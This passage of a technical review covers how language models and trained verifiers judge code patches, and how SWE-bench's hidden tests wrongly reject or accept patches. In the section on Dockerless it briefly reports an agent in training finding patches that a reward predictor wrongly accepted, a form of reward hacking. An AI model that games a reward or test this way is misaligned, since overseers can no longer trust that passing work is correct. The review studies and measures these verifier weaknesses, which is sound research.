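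*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor in which the judge sees two programs for the same problem and has to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't use extended reasoning, was right 58% of the time, while the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 82% of the time. Even Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 71%, beating models with up to 70 billion parameters trained specifically as judges.

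To test newer models, Deng and colleagues collected 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USACO contests. Five language models and five human programmers had written the programs, and a third of the programs had passed the official tests. The models in this table saw only the problem description and the program, and had no tools. For each program they judged incorrect, they also had to supply an input that would make it fail, unless they thought it wouldn't compile.

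| Model | Accuracy, easier problems | Accuracy, harder problems | Wrong programs broken, harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 82.4% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.7% | 82.9% | 71.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.7% | 66.9% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 66.4% | 64.6% | 21.7% |
| Always "reject" | 66.7% | 66.7% | – |

The strongest models are far above the baseline, while the two smallest are close to it or below it. GPT-5.5 still rejects too many programs. On the harder problems, it rejected about 20% of the correct programs but accepted only about 4% of the wrong ones.

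If a model exposed a bug in a program that the official tests had accepted, Deng and colleagues counted that program as wrong. The model therefore wasn't penalized for finding the bug, and these scores don't purely measure how well models predict the official verdict.

Writing more didn't make one model better than another. On the harder problems, Claude Opus 4.8 produced about 41,000 tokens per program and GPT-5.5 about 9,400.

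### Recognising a program instead of tracing it

A judge might reach the right verdict without working out what the code does. It may remember a solution to the problem, or it may associate a certain style with good code.

Memorising verdicts is unlikely to help a model much. Zhao and colleagues point out that the contest site Codeforces has about 9,800 problems but 270 million submitted programs. They also found that even when a model could solve a problem, it often misjudged other programs written for it.

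The pairs of correct and buggy code test this more directly. As with the paired DeepSWE patches, a judge that only recognised the problem would be right half the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were right 86% of the time on HumanEval. HumanEval's solutions have been public for years, so the models might have noticed that the buggy version differed from a solution they remembered. But they also rejected a quarter of the correct originals, which a judge relying on memory would be unlikely to do.

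Style seems to have some influence. Removing comments doesn't change what a program does, yet in *CodeJudgeBench* it slightly lowered the average accuracy of 12 judges, from 70.3% to 69.3%, though Claude 4 Sonnet improved by about a point. Swapping the order of the two programs changed some models' accuracy by up to 14 points, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was fairly stable.

Accuracy also depended on which model had written the code. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly judged 90.5% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but 72.9% of its own, perhaps because its own mistakes are subtler. But Jiang and colleagues found that the judges' relative performance changed too, with one doing comparatively well on Claude's code and another on Gemini's, which is harder to explain by a difference in difficulty.

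Asking a model for an input that breaks the program is a stronger test than asking only for a verdict, because a model can reject code on a vague impression that it looks wrong. Deng and colleagues also used 1,046 programs that had passed a contest site's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. Qwen3.6 35B and GPT-5.5 rejected similar shares of these programs (87.6% and 89.9%), but Qwen found a breaking input for only 10.9%, compared with 77.0% for GPT-5.5.

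A breaking input doesn't prove that the judge traced the code, since a very large input can make many slow programs fail even if the judge doesn't understand them. The test also doesn't work for acceptances, because a correct program has no breaking input.

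## Scoring repository patches without seeing the tests

An issue on a real project usually gives much less detail than a contest problem. It may describe a crash without specifying what error message the fixed code should give. A judge who can't see the tests has to guess such details as well as read the code. Researchers can train a model to do this on many past attempts and their test results. The model may learn what faulty code looks like and what projects' tests tend to check.

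### Turning "yes" into a score

Shum and colleagues generated training data for their verifier, SWE-RM, by having Claude Sonnet 4 and two Qwen3-Coder models make more than 400,000 attempts at tasks from four collections. They labelled each attempt by running the task's fail-to-pass tests. Many attempts had failed, stopped early or contained broken commands, and about 100,000 were usable.

The labels don't quite match SWE-bench's verdicts. An attempt that fixed the bug but broke an older feature could count as a success, because the labeling apparently didn't use the pass-to-pass tests. Shum and colleagues also dropped every task that no attempt had solved, since such tasks often have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This makes the labels cleaner but leaves the verifier with fewer training examples whose tests depend on unstated details.

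SWE-RM reads the full record of an attempt, followed by the patch, and answers whether the agent resolved the request. The answer is a single word, "yes" or "no". The model gives each word a probability, and the score is the share that goes to "yes":

```
score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))
```

If the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no", the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Training raises the probability of the word that matches the label.

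SWE-RM answers in one word, so it cannot trace the code in writing. But its input includes the agent's reasoning, the commands the agent ran and their output, including the results of any existing project tests among them. SWE-RM therefore predicts the verdict without running code itself, but it often has the results of code that the agent ran.

### Ranking attempts and choosing among them

Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Besides AUC, they measured calibration error. They sorted the attempts into ten bands by score and compared the average score in each band with the share of its attempts that had passed. The calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of attempts in each band.

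The table compares SWE-RM with two older verifiers that also score attempts by reading them. One is from SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks, and the other is from DeepSWE, a 2025 coding-agent project unrelated to the benchmark of the same name.

| Verifier | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | Best of 32, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Max | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
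| None (one attempt) | – | – | 51.6% | – | – | 67.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE, by reading | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

"Flash" and "Max" are the Qwen3-Coder models that made the attempts, and "best of 32" is the success rate when the verifier chooses which attempt to submit.

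SWE-Gym's verifier has almost the same AUC as SWE-RM on Flash's attempts, yet using it to choose among them was no better than submitting a single attempt. One likely reason is that a verifier can reach a high AUC just by estimating how difficult each task is. If 90% of attempts pass on half of the tasks and 10% pass on the other half, a verifier that only tells the two kinds of task apart has an AUC of 0.90, but it can't help choose among attempts at the same task because it gives them all the same score.

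The length of the attempts may also matter. SWE-Gym's verifier accepts about 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited their own verifier to that length, it could score only 12.5% of attempts, and its best-of-32 result was 67.4%. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it scored every attempt and its best-of-32 result was 74.4%.

Selection improved little beyond 25,000 training examples, but calibration continued to improve. The calibration error fell from 0.481 with 500 examples to 0.137 with 25,000 and 0.067 with 100,000.

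### Why equally good selectors can give unequal rewards

In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that raised the success rate by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when they chose among attempts. Verifier A had a higher AUC than verifier B (0.764 versus 0.669) and a lower calibration error (0.077 versus 0.210). When the verifiers supplied the rewards for reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved steadily, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

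Selection depends only on which attempt gets the highest score, whereas training uses the score of every attempt. Here is an invented example with four attempts at one task:

| Attempt | Verdict | Scores from a good ranker | Scores from a poor ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | pass | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3 | fail | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | fail | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Both rankers choose attempt 1, which passes. But common training methods compare each reward with the group average and make the agent more likely to repeat attempts that scored above it. The good ranker's average is 0.50, so training encourages attempts 1 and 2 and discourages the others. The poor ranker's average is 0.625, so training discourages attempt 2, which is correct, and slightly encourages attempt 3, which is wrong.

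Calibration errors affect this kind of training when they vary between attempts, for example when a verifier is overconfident only about long ones. Adding 0.1 to every score worsens calibration but doesn't affect training, because the differences from the group average stay the same. Verifier B was worse at both ranking and calibration, and the two verifiers had learned from different mixtures of data, so the experiment doesn't show which of these differences caused the collapse.

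SWE-RM's best-known training result also depends on real tests. An agent rewarded by the tests alone reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and one rewarded by the tests plus SWE-RM's score reached 54.8%. The first agent improved slowly and levelled off early. A third, rewarded by SWE-RM's score alone, learned faster at first but did less well later in training. The 3-point gain is evidence that a graded score can supplement test results, but it doesn't show that the score can replace them.

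### Dockerless and the reference patch

Dockerless (Zeng et al., June 2026) doesn't take the agent's record as input, so it can't use the results of tests that the agent ran. But its input does include the reference patch, which shows one way to pass the hidden tests.

Dockerless works in stages, all using the same 9-billion-parameter model:

1. It reads the issue and the reference patch and writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else might break.
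2. For each question, a separate agent searches the repository with read-only commands and reports what it found. Its instructions give priority to existing tests.
3. The model reads the issue, both patches and the reports, and answers 1 for a correct patch or 0 for an incorrect one. The score is the share of probability that goes to 1.

The prompts for the first two stages don't include the patch that Dockerless is evaluating, so the searching agents can't follow a function call that appears only in that patch. The faulty Django date patch described earlier called a `format` function different from Python's built-in one. Dockerless would detect this only if an agent happened to report it while answering a question about the reference fix.

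Zeng and colleagues trained the model on examples from GLM-5, a larger model that went through the same stages. They kept only the examples where GLM-5's answer matched the real test result. This filter removes misleading explanations, but it also tends to remove the patches that GLM-5 most often misjudged.

They then measured AUC on 500 patches from SWE-bench Verified and 276 from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which covers several programming languages. Half of the patches in each set had passed.

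| Verifier | SWE-bench Verified | Multi-SWE-bench Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerless | 0.810 | 0.721 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.759 | 0.595 |
| GLM-5 | 0.732 | 0.625 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.707 | 0.639 |
| DeepSWE, by reading | 0.667 | 0.629 |
| R2E-Gym, by reading | 0.643 | 0.551 |
| SWE-Gym | 0.610 | 0.537 |

Dockerless beat the best general model by 5.1 points on the first set and 8.2 on the second. The general models also had the reference patch, so access to it doesn't explain Dockerless's lead over them. It may explain part of the lead over the three older verifiers at the bottom, which didn't have the patch.

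The way the models answered may account for some of the lead too. Zeng and colleagues asked the general models only for a 1 or a 0, while Dockerless gave a graded score. With only two possible scores, many pairs of passing and failing patches are tied, and each tie counts as half. The AUC then simplifies to an average:

```
AUC of a yes-or-no judge
    = ( share of passing patches accepted
        + share of failing patches rejected ) / 2
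```

On the ten programs used at the start to define these measures, the predictor's graded scores gave an AUC of 0.76. If it had answered only "pass" or "fail", it would have accepted 5 of the 7 passing programs and rejected 2 of the 3 failing ones, for an AUC of 0.69. That 7-point drop is larger than Dockerless's 5.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, but smaller than its 12.6-point lead on Multi-SWE-bench Flash. A fair comparison would read the general models' probabilities too, or ask them for a confidence score.

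Exploring the repository seems to have helped only modestly. On SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.783 with no questions, 0.810 with four, and about 0.80 with six or eight. An AUC near 0.8 measured on 500 patches is uncertain by about 0.04 either way. The comparison is somewhat more precise because the patches were the same each time, but the gain could still be partly due to chance.

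Dockerless's AUC of 0.810 isn't comparable with SWE-RM's 0.783 because the two come from different studies. SWE-Gym's verifier had an AUC of 0.776 on Flash's attempts in Shum and colleagues' test and 0.610 in the Dockerless test. DeepSWE's fell from 0.758 to 0.667. The choice of attempts can evidently change an AUC by much more than the 0.027 difference between SWE-RM and Dockerless.

### Dockerless as a replacement for tests in training

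Zeng and colleagues also trained a coding agent with rewards from Dockerless alone and compared it with agents rewarded by DeepSWE's verifier or by real tests. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, one with tasks in other programming languages and one with longer tasks.

| Reward | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
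| DeepSWE's verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Real tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

As a training reward, Dockerless came close to real tests, but real tests added only 0.4 to 3.6 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between the two rewards was two tasks out of 500. A longer run in which real tests brought a large improvement would test Dockerless more strictly and give the agent more opportunity to find patches that Dockerless wrongly accepts. The Dockerless run lasted 50 steps. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent with a predictor that didn't reason, it took about 20 steps for the agent to find patches that the predictor wrongly accepted.

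Dockerless saved time only by avoiding environment setup. The agent spent about 38 minutes on an average attempt, and Dockerless then took about three minutes to judge it, longer than running the tests took. Dockerless is therefore most useful for a repository that has a known fix but no working environment.

### Agentic Rubrics and what each verifier sees

In the checklist method of Raghavendra and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a list of requirements, each with a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads a patch and marks each requirement as met or not. The score is the weight of the requirements met divided by the total weight. The method uses neither a reference patch nor the agent's record. Sonnet can run commands while it writes the checklist, but the patch is never run.

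| Verifier | Reference patch | Agent's record, including test output | Explores the repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | no | yes | no |
| Dockerless | yes | no | yes |
| General models in Zeng and colleagues' comparison | yes | no | no |
| Agentic Rubrics | no | no | yes, to write the checklist |

Raghavendra and colleagues left out the agent's record because earlier work had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a verifier. Li's randomised experiment found no such effect from agents' final messages, but a full record contains much more, including real evidence. Nobody seems to have published a test of SWE-RM that scores the same attempts with the output of the agent's test runs removed.

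The checklists' AUC of 0.886, reported earlier, is higher than SWE-RM's or Dockerless's, but all three were measured on different sets of attempts. The checklists were scored on attempts by Qwen3-32B, which succeeded only 22.6% of the time, and a weaker agent's failures may be easier to recognise.

Some of the checklists' requirements went beyond what the tests covered. Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-5 to review cases in which a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classified 54% of the objections as useful, such as those identifying a missed edge case. The other 46% included requirements for one particular fix and requirements that conflicted with the issue.

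### Running self-written tests

None of the verifiers discussed so far runs the patch, so a wrong score could come from misreading the code or from not knowing the hidden tests. To separate these causes, a model can write tests from the issue without seeing the hidden ones, and a computer can run them on each patch. This removes simulation error for the inputs the written tests cover. The remaining errors come from not knowing what the hidden tests check or from writing poor tests.

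Raghavendra and colleagues included this control. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote a test file for each issue, and the verifier used the test results to choose among 16 attempts.

| How the attempt was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Running self-written tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 reading the issue and patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
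| GPT-5 using a checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Hidden tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

The last row shows the most any method could achieve with these attempts. Running self-written tests closed 38% of the gap between random choice and this limit for Qwen3-32B and 36% for Qwen3-Coder. The checklist closed 63% and 56% without running any patch.

The methods that only read code couldn't see the hidden tests either. The model that wrote its own tests had the issue and the whole repository, at least as much information as the reading methods had, so not seeing the hidden tests can't explain why running the written tests did worse. Some of the losses must have come from the tests the model wrote.

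Self-written tests leave many attempts tied. Suppose 8 of the 16 attempts pass all the tests, but only 5 of those are correct. The tests give no reason to prefer one of the eight, so a random choice among them is right 62.5% of the time. A reader can still compare their code. When Sonnet failed to produce a usable test file for a task, every attempt at that task scored zero, so they were all tied.

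Shum and colleagues report similar results. Using tests written by a method called Agentless to choose among Qwen3-Coder-Max's 32 attempts gave a success rate of 65.0%, below the 67.0% for a single attempt. DeepSWE has two verifiers, one that runs tests it writes itself and one that only reads. They scored nearly the same, 67.6% and 66.2% respectively.

Both of DeepSWE's verifiers build on *R2E-Gym* (2025), which compared reading patches, running tests, and combining the two. Its agent solved 34.4% of SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt. Choosing among patches by reading them or by running self-written tests levelled off at about 42% to 43%, but combining the methods reached 51.0%. This large gain suggests that reading and running lead to different mistakes, many of them avoidable. If not having the hidden tests had been the main limit on both methods, combining them should have added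 little, because the combination didn't have those tests either.

### Tests that reject correct patches

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured separately whether a verifier is too strict and whether it is too lenient, which choosing the best of several attempts doesn't show. They gave 19 models the issue and repository for 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the model had to write a program that could accept or reject any patch, and the program could run the patched code. They then tested the programs on 190 valid patches and 444 invalid ones.

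| Model that wrote the program | Valid patches accepted | Invalid patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 79.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.8% | 78.5% |
| Average of all 19 models | 40.2% | 90.6% |

A program that crashed or gave no answer counted as wrong in both columns. But most of the errors on valid patches were probably explicit rejections, as they were for every model across the whole benchmark, which also covers tasks other than code.

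This bias is the reverse of the one in Bogomolov and Zharov's experiment, where models that read the real tests usually predicted that they would pass. A model that writes its own tests can add an unjustified requirement, and one is enough to reject a correct patch. In detailed records for nine of the models, again across all kinds of tasks, between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every candidate for their task.

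Very few of these errors can be due to missing test content. Yin and colleagues labelled each patch according to the task's requirements and kept only tasks where the official tests agreed with every label. This excluded any patch that met the stated requirements but failed the tests because of an unstated detail. A program that checked exactly what the task required would therefore have made no mistakes. This benchmark mostly measures how well models write tests.

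One of GPT-6 Astra's programs rejected all four valid patches for a Django issue because of a single bad rule. The issue concerned references to the wrong model, and the program rejected any patch that edited a file called `__init__.py`, without running the patch. Such files are often nearly empty, but in Django this one contains ordinary source code, and the developers' fix changed it.

GPT-6 Astra tested its program before submitting it, but its sample of a correct patch edited another file, `query.py`, so the test never triggered the rule. With three other combinations of software and reasoning settings, the same model wrote programs that judged all 14 patches for this issue correctly. For a Matplotlib issue, two of its programs allowed edits only in certain folders and again rejected all four valid patches, because those patches changed the 3D plotting code, which was in a different folder.

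### Better instructions for writing tests

Better instructions can prevent some of these mistakes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent nine general rules and a list of the evidence its tests would have access to. One rule is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct code from incorrect code, for example by checking an error's type instead of its exact message.

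The evaluation of Veritas used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement with the official verdicts on 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks, counting a missing answer as wrong. With the same model, GLM-5.2, seven ordinary coding agents scored between 0.396 and 0.693, and Veritas scored 0.720. A second run of Veritas scored 0.741, so its lead over the best ordinary agent in the first run is not much larger than the difference between its two runs.

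If about a third of the patches were correct, a kappa of 0.72 corresponds to roughly 88% accuracy, compared with 67% for always answering "fail". But the patches were fairly simple to judge, since they were mainly the developers' fix, an empty patch, and the developers' fix with one line missing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real attempts, which differ from the developers' fix in less predictable ways, may be harder to judge.

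Some of the errors were missing verdicts rather than wrong ones. In the second run, 15 of the 435 patches received no verdict. Without the list of available evidence, that number rose to 46 and kappa fell to 0.579, but agreement on the patches that did receive a verdict barely changed.

Zhang and colleagues also give an example, from a simulated airline service rather than code, in which the verifier's author did lack information. A customer with silver membership booked a basic-economy ticket and asked to use her full free baggage allowance. Claude Code wrote a verifier without seeing the airline's policy and assumed that basic economy included no free bags. The policy gave silver members one free bag, so the verifier rejected a correct booking. When Claude Code could search a library of airline rules, it found a rule that tied the allowance to membership, and its new verifier accepted the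 booking.

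## What hidden tests demand or miss relative to the task description

Developers usually write tests to check their own fix, not every fix that would work. This leads to overspecified tests and weak test suites, the two reasons why correct code can fail and incorrect code can pass.

### A crash fix that had to return "0-0-0"

One SWE-bench Verified task concerns `SelectDateWidget`, the part of Django that lets people choose a date from three menus. It crashed with an `OverflowError` when a request contained an extremely large year, month or day. In condensed form, the code was:

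```python
try:
    date = datetime.date(int(y), int(m), int(d))
except ValueError:
    return "%s-%s-%s" % (y or 0, m or 0, d or 0)
```

For an impossible date such as 31 February 2026, Python raises a `ValueError` and the widget returns the submitted values as text, `2026-2-31`. The obvious fix is to catch the new error too, by changing the third line to `except (ValueError, OverflowError):`. This stops the crash, and a request for the year 99999999999 now returns that year with its month and day.

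The hidden test requires the text `0-0-0`, which the developers' fix returns. The issue doesn't specify a return value, so the obvious fix solves the reported problem but fails the task.

Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University use this example in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, a November 2026 study that measures how common overspecified tests are.

### Rating tests from 1 to 4

Their method starts by imagining several competent developers who know the repository and have read the description, but haven't seen the tests or the original fix. If each wrote a correct fix, would all of the fixes pass the fail-to-pass tests?

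| Score | What the tests check | Do all reasonable correct fixes pass? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The behaviour in the description, or the description's own example | yes |
| 2 | Also details that a careful reader would infer, such as a standard type of error | yes |
| 3 | Visible behaviour, but only one of several valid choices, such as an exact message | no |
| 4 | How the fix works internally, such as a private function or a name the description never mentions | no |

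Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate each task. The models read the description and the changes to the test files, but not the repository or the reference patch. For every requirement in the tests, they had to decide whether the description or a convention settled it. If neither did, they tried to describe a reasonable fix that would fail the tests. A task was flagged as overspecified only if both models rated it 3 or 4.

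Checking the ratings required tasks with known answers. The overspecified examples included 112 tasks that OpenAI had left out of SWE-bench Verified, where all three human annotators thought the tests might reject valid fixes. Another 75 came from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a corrected version of that benchmark, had collected 119 publicly reported problem tasks and revised 102 of them, 75 because their tests were too narrow.

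The 157 examples of fair tests came from SWE-bench Verified. All three annotators had approved them, and at least 90% of the top 30 leaderboard submissions had solved them with patches that differed from one another.

Aggarwal and Hu developed their instructions on 138 of these tasks, then ran the final version once on the other 206. Together, the two models flagged 100 of the 112 overspecified tasks (89%) and 4 of the 94 fair ones (4%). GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have wrongly flagged 18% of the fair tasks. Together, the two models found 97% of the overspecified tasks from SWE-bench but only 78% of those from SWE-bench Pro, whose longer descriptions specify more of what the tests check.

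These examples were all fairly clear cases, so the accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown. Each of the four false flags involved a real choice that the description left open, such as the order of a list or the wording of an error message, but nearly every submission made the choice that the test required.

Across the full benchmarks, the models flagged 117 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks (35%). The second figure is less certain because Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-bench Pro tasks with tests known to be fair, so they couldn't measure how often the models flagged tasks wrongly there. The models also couldn't look in the repository, where an existing convention might settle a detail.

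On average, the top 30 submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others. Harder tasks were more likely to be flagged, but the solve rates still differed by more than 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty.

### Loosening the tests and regrading failed patches

A low success rate doesn't prove that the tests rejected correct patches. Aggarwal and Hu therefore loosened the tests and ran the failed patches again. They used 2,186 patches for 108 of the flagged tasks, all of which had failed at least one fail-to-pass test but no pass-to-pass tests. The procedure had three steps:

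1. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests to remove only the requirements that the description left open. It saw the reference patch and the reasons for the flag, but none of the patches awaiting regrading.
2. The new tests had to reject the unfixed code, accept the reference patch, and accept the submissions that had solved the original task.
3. Patches that passed all the tests after this change counted as reversals.

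Claude produced valid new tests for 93 tasks and declined to change the other 15. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) now passed.

Loosening any test will let more patches pass, whether or not the test was unfair. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu took 79 tasks that neither model had flagged and forced Claude to loosen one requirement in each. In this control, 120 of the 417 patches that had previously failed (29%) passed. Five tasks accounted for 96 of them. Inspecting some of these patches suggested that most had missed a related case that the removed requirement covered. When Claude was free to decline, it left all 79 tasks unchanged.

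Judging by the control, some of the 1,331 reversals probably came from tests that had become too weak. One flagged task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that puts such data in `~/.local/share`. The test required the cache directory instead. All 30 top submissions failed it but passed the loosened test, and at least one had used the location named in the issue. But the loosened test would also accept `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

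Aggarwal and Hu therefore call the resulting score increases of 33 to 60 tasks per submission an upper bound. They inspected only a small sample of the reversed patches. The experiment also doesn't independently check the flags, because Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two judges and also edited the tests.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

Human reviews support the conclusion that overspecified tests are common. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

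- 35.5% had tests that enforced a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentioned, so any fix without a function of that name failed.
- 18.8% had tests for additional features. In one case, the developers had fixed three bugs in a SymPy function at once. The task described only one of them, but the tests covered all three.
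- 5.1% had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The first two groups contain about 75 tasks, or 15% of the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu's 23% is higher, but they examined all 500 tasks and also counted milder cases.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. In the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), an automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks from the benchmark's 731 tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

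The same audit reports that the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had risen to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. In about 69 tasks, the engineers judged that the main problem was tests that check too little, so the model must also have passed at least about 36 tasks where the main problem was an overly strict test or a poor description. It may have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the repository or remembered them from training.

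### Tests that accept wrong patches

Three projects looked for the opposite error by writing new tests for patches that had already passed.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests, and two people reviewed every case where an agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results. One task required a statistical plotting function to handle missing data. In the original test, `x` and `y` had missing values at the same positions, so an agent's patch passed even though it raised an error when only `x` had a gap. The study found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks with inadequate tests. Of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

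They also found errors in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. In one Django log, it treated the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test name. These errors affected the required-test lists for 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting them showed that 79 accepted patches should have failed. A predictor that traced the code perfectly would have got those 79 original verdicts wrong.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied 877 accepted patches from three coding agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break a test elsewhere and still pass. Running all of each project's tests showed that this had happened with 7.8% of the patches.

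They then used a method called PatchDiff to look for differences that existing tests had missed. It finds functions that lead to the changed code and prompts GPT-4o mini to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove flaky results. PatchDiff found a difference from the reference patch in 29.6% of the accepted patches.

A difference isn't necessarily a mistake, so Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. One wrong patch addressed a bug in SymPy, which rejected ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The patch disabled the check in that mode, so SymPy would also accept points that did have imaginary coordinates.

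Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't judge the other 51 patches because the issues didn't specify the behavior in question. One issue, for example, was about an error in saving a Matplotlib figure. An agent's patch left the figure without its drawing surface after reloading, while the developers' fix kept the surface available, and the issue didn't specify which should happen. They estimate that about 11% of accepted patches are wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%.

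Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, tested many more patches. They had GPT-5 write tests for code that was related to each fix but that the existing tests didn't reach. GPT-5 then created slightly wrong versions of the reference patch that still passed the tests, and wrote more tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches from the top 30 submissions (19.8%), across 251 tasks. The leading submission's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

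### When the stronger tests are overspecified

GPT-5 had access to the reference patch when it wrote the new tests, so the tests could require an arbitrary choice made in that patch. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found this problem in 53 tasks.

In one of these tasks, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain binary data. The developers' fix limited the displayed text to 42 characters. A new test enforced this limit, although the issue set no limit and the display function's default is 240.

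Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for these 53 tasks by hand, and the 2,184 rejections come from the corrected versions. Without those tasks, 1,683 rejections remain, or 15.2% of the 11,041 patches. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but that is a share of tasks and doesn't show how many of the rejected patches were correct.

Some of the remaining rejections are clearly justified. An agent's patch for Sphinx, a documentation tool, turned the expression `A[()]` into `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. Others are debatable. One task was to change how Django passes a password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The developers' fix converted the password to text first. A new test used a number as the password, and 25 accepted patches failed it because they omitted the conversion.

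Python requires text there, so a numeric password would cause an error. But the issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A developer could reasonably assume that a password is already text, so this test might also be rated 3 on Aggarwal and Hu's scale. Running their two judges on all the SWE-ABS tests would help show how common such cases are.

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and found the same trade-off more widely, in that extra tests expose missed faults but sometimes reject valid alternatives. They also point out that a model-written test can repeat the misreading of the issue that produced a wrong patch, so stronger tests may still miss some wrong patches.

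### How often correctness and the verdict differ

No study has directly measured how often a perfect judge of correctness would disagree with SWE-bench's tests, but we can roughly estimate it from the results above. Aggarwal and Hu's top 30 submissions had 15,000 results on SWE-bench Verified, and 11,162 (74.4%) were passes. The 1,331 reversals are 8.9% of all results. If 19.8% of the passes were also wrong, as the SWE-ABS tests suggest, that would add another 14.7% of all results.

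| Correct but rejected | Wrong but accepted | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,331 reversals: 8.9% | SWE-ABS share: 14.7% | about 24% |
| All 1,331 reversals: 8.9% | PatchDiff share: 8.2% | about 17% |
| Reversals beyond the control rate: 4.7% | PatchDiff share: 8.2% | about 13% |

The first row is an upper estimate because it counts every reversed patch as correct and every patch that failed a SWE-ABS test as wrong. The second row uses Wang, Pradel and Liu's estimate that 11% of accepted patches are wrong. The third row also assumes that, as in the forced control, 29% of the failed patches would have passed after any loosening.

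The second row applies a more consistent standard than the first. Counting a reversed patch as correct means accepting any reasonable choice where the task description doesn't specify the behavior, and the same standard should apply to accepted patches. Wang, Pradel and Liu counted a patch as wrong only when they were certain, whereas the SWE-ABS tests may reject some patches for reasonable choices.

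The true value could exceed even the upper estimate, because Aggarwal and Hu's judges miss some overspecified tests and no set of new tests finds every bug. The calculation also combines different groups of submissions. The three agents in the PatchDiff study were older and solved fewer tasks than the current top 30.

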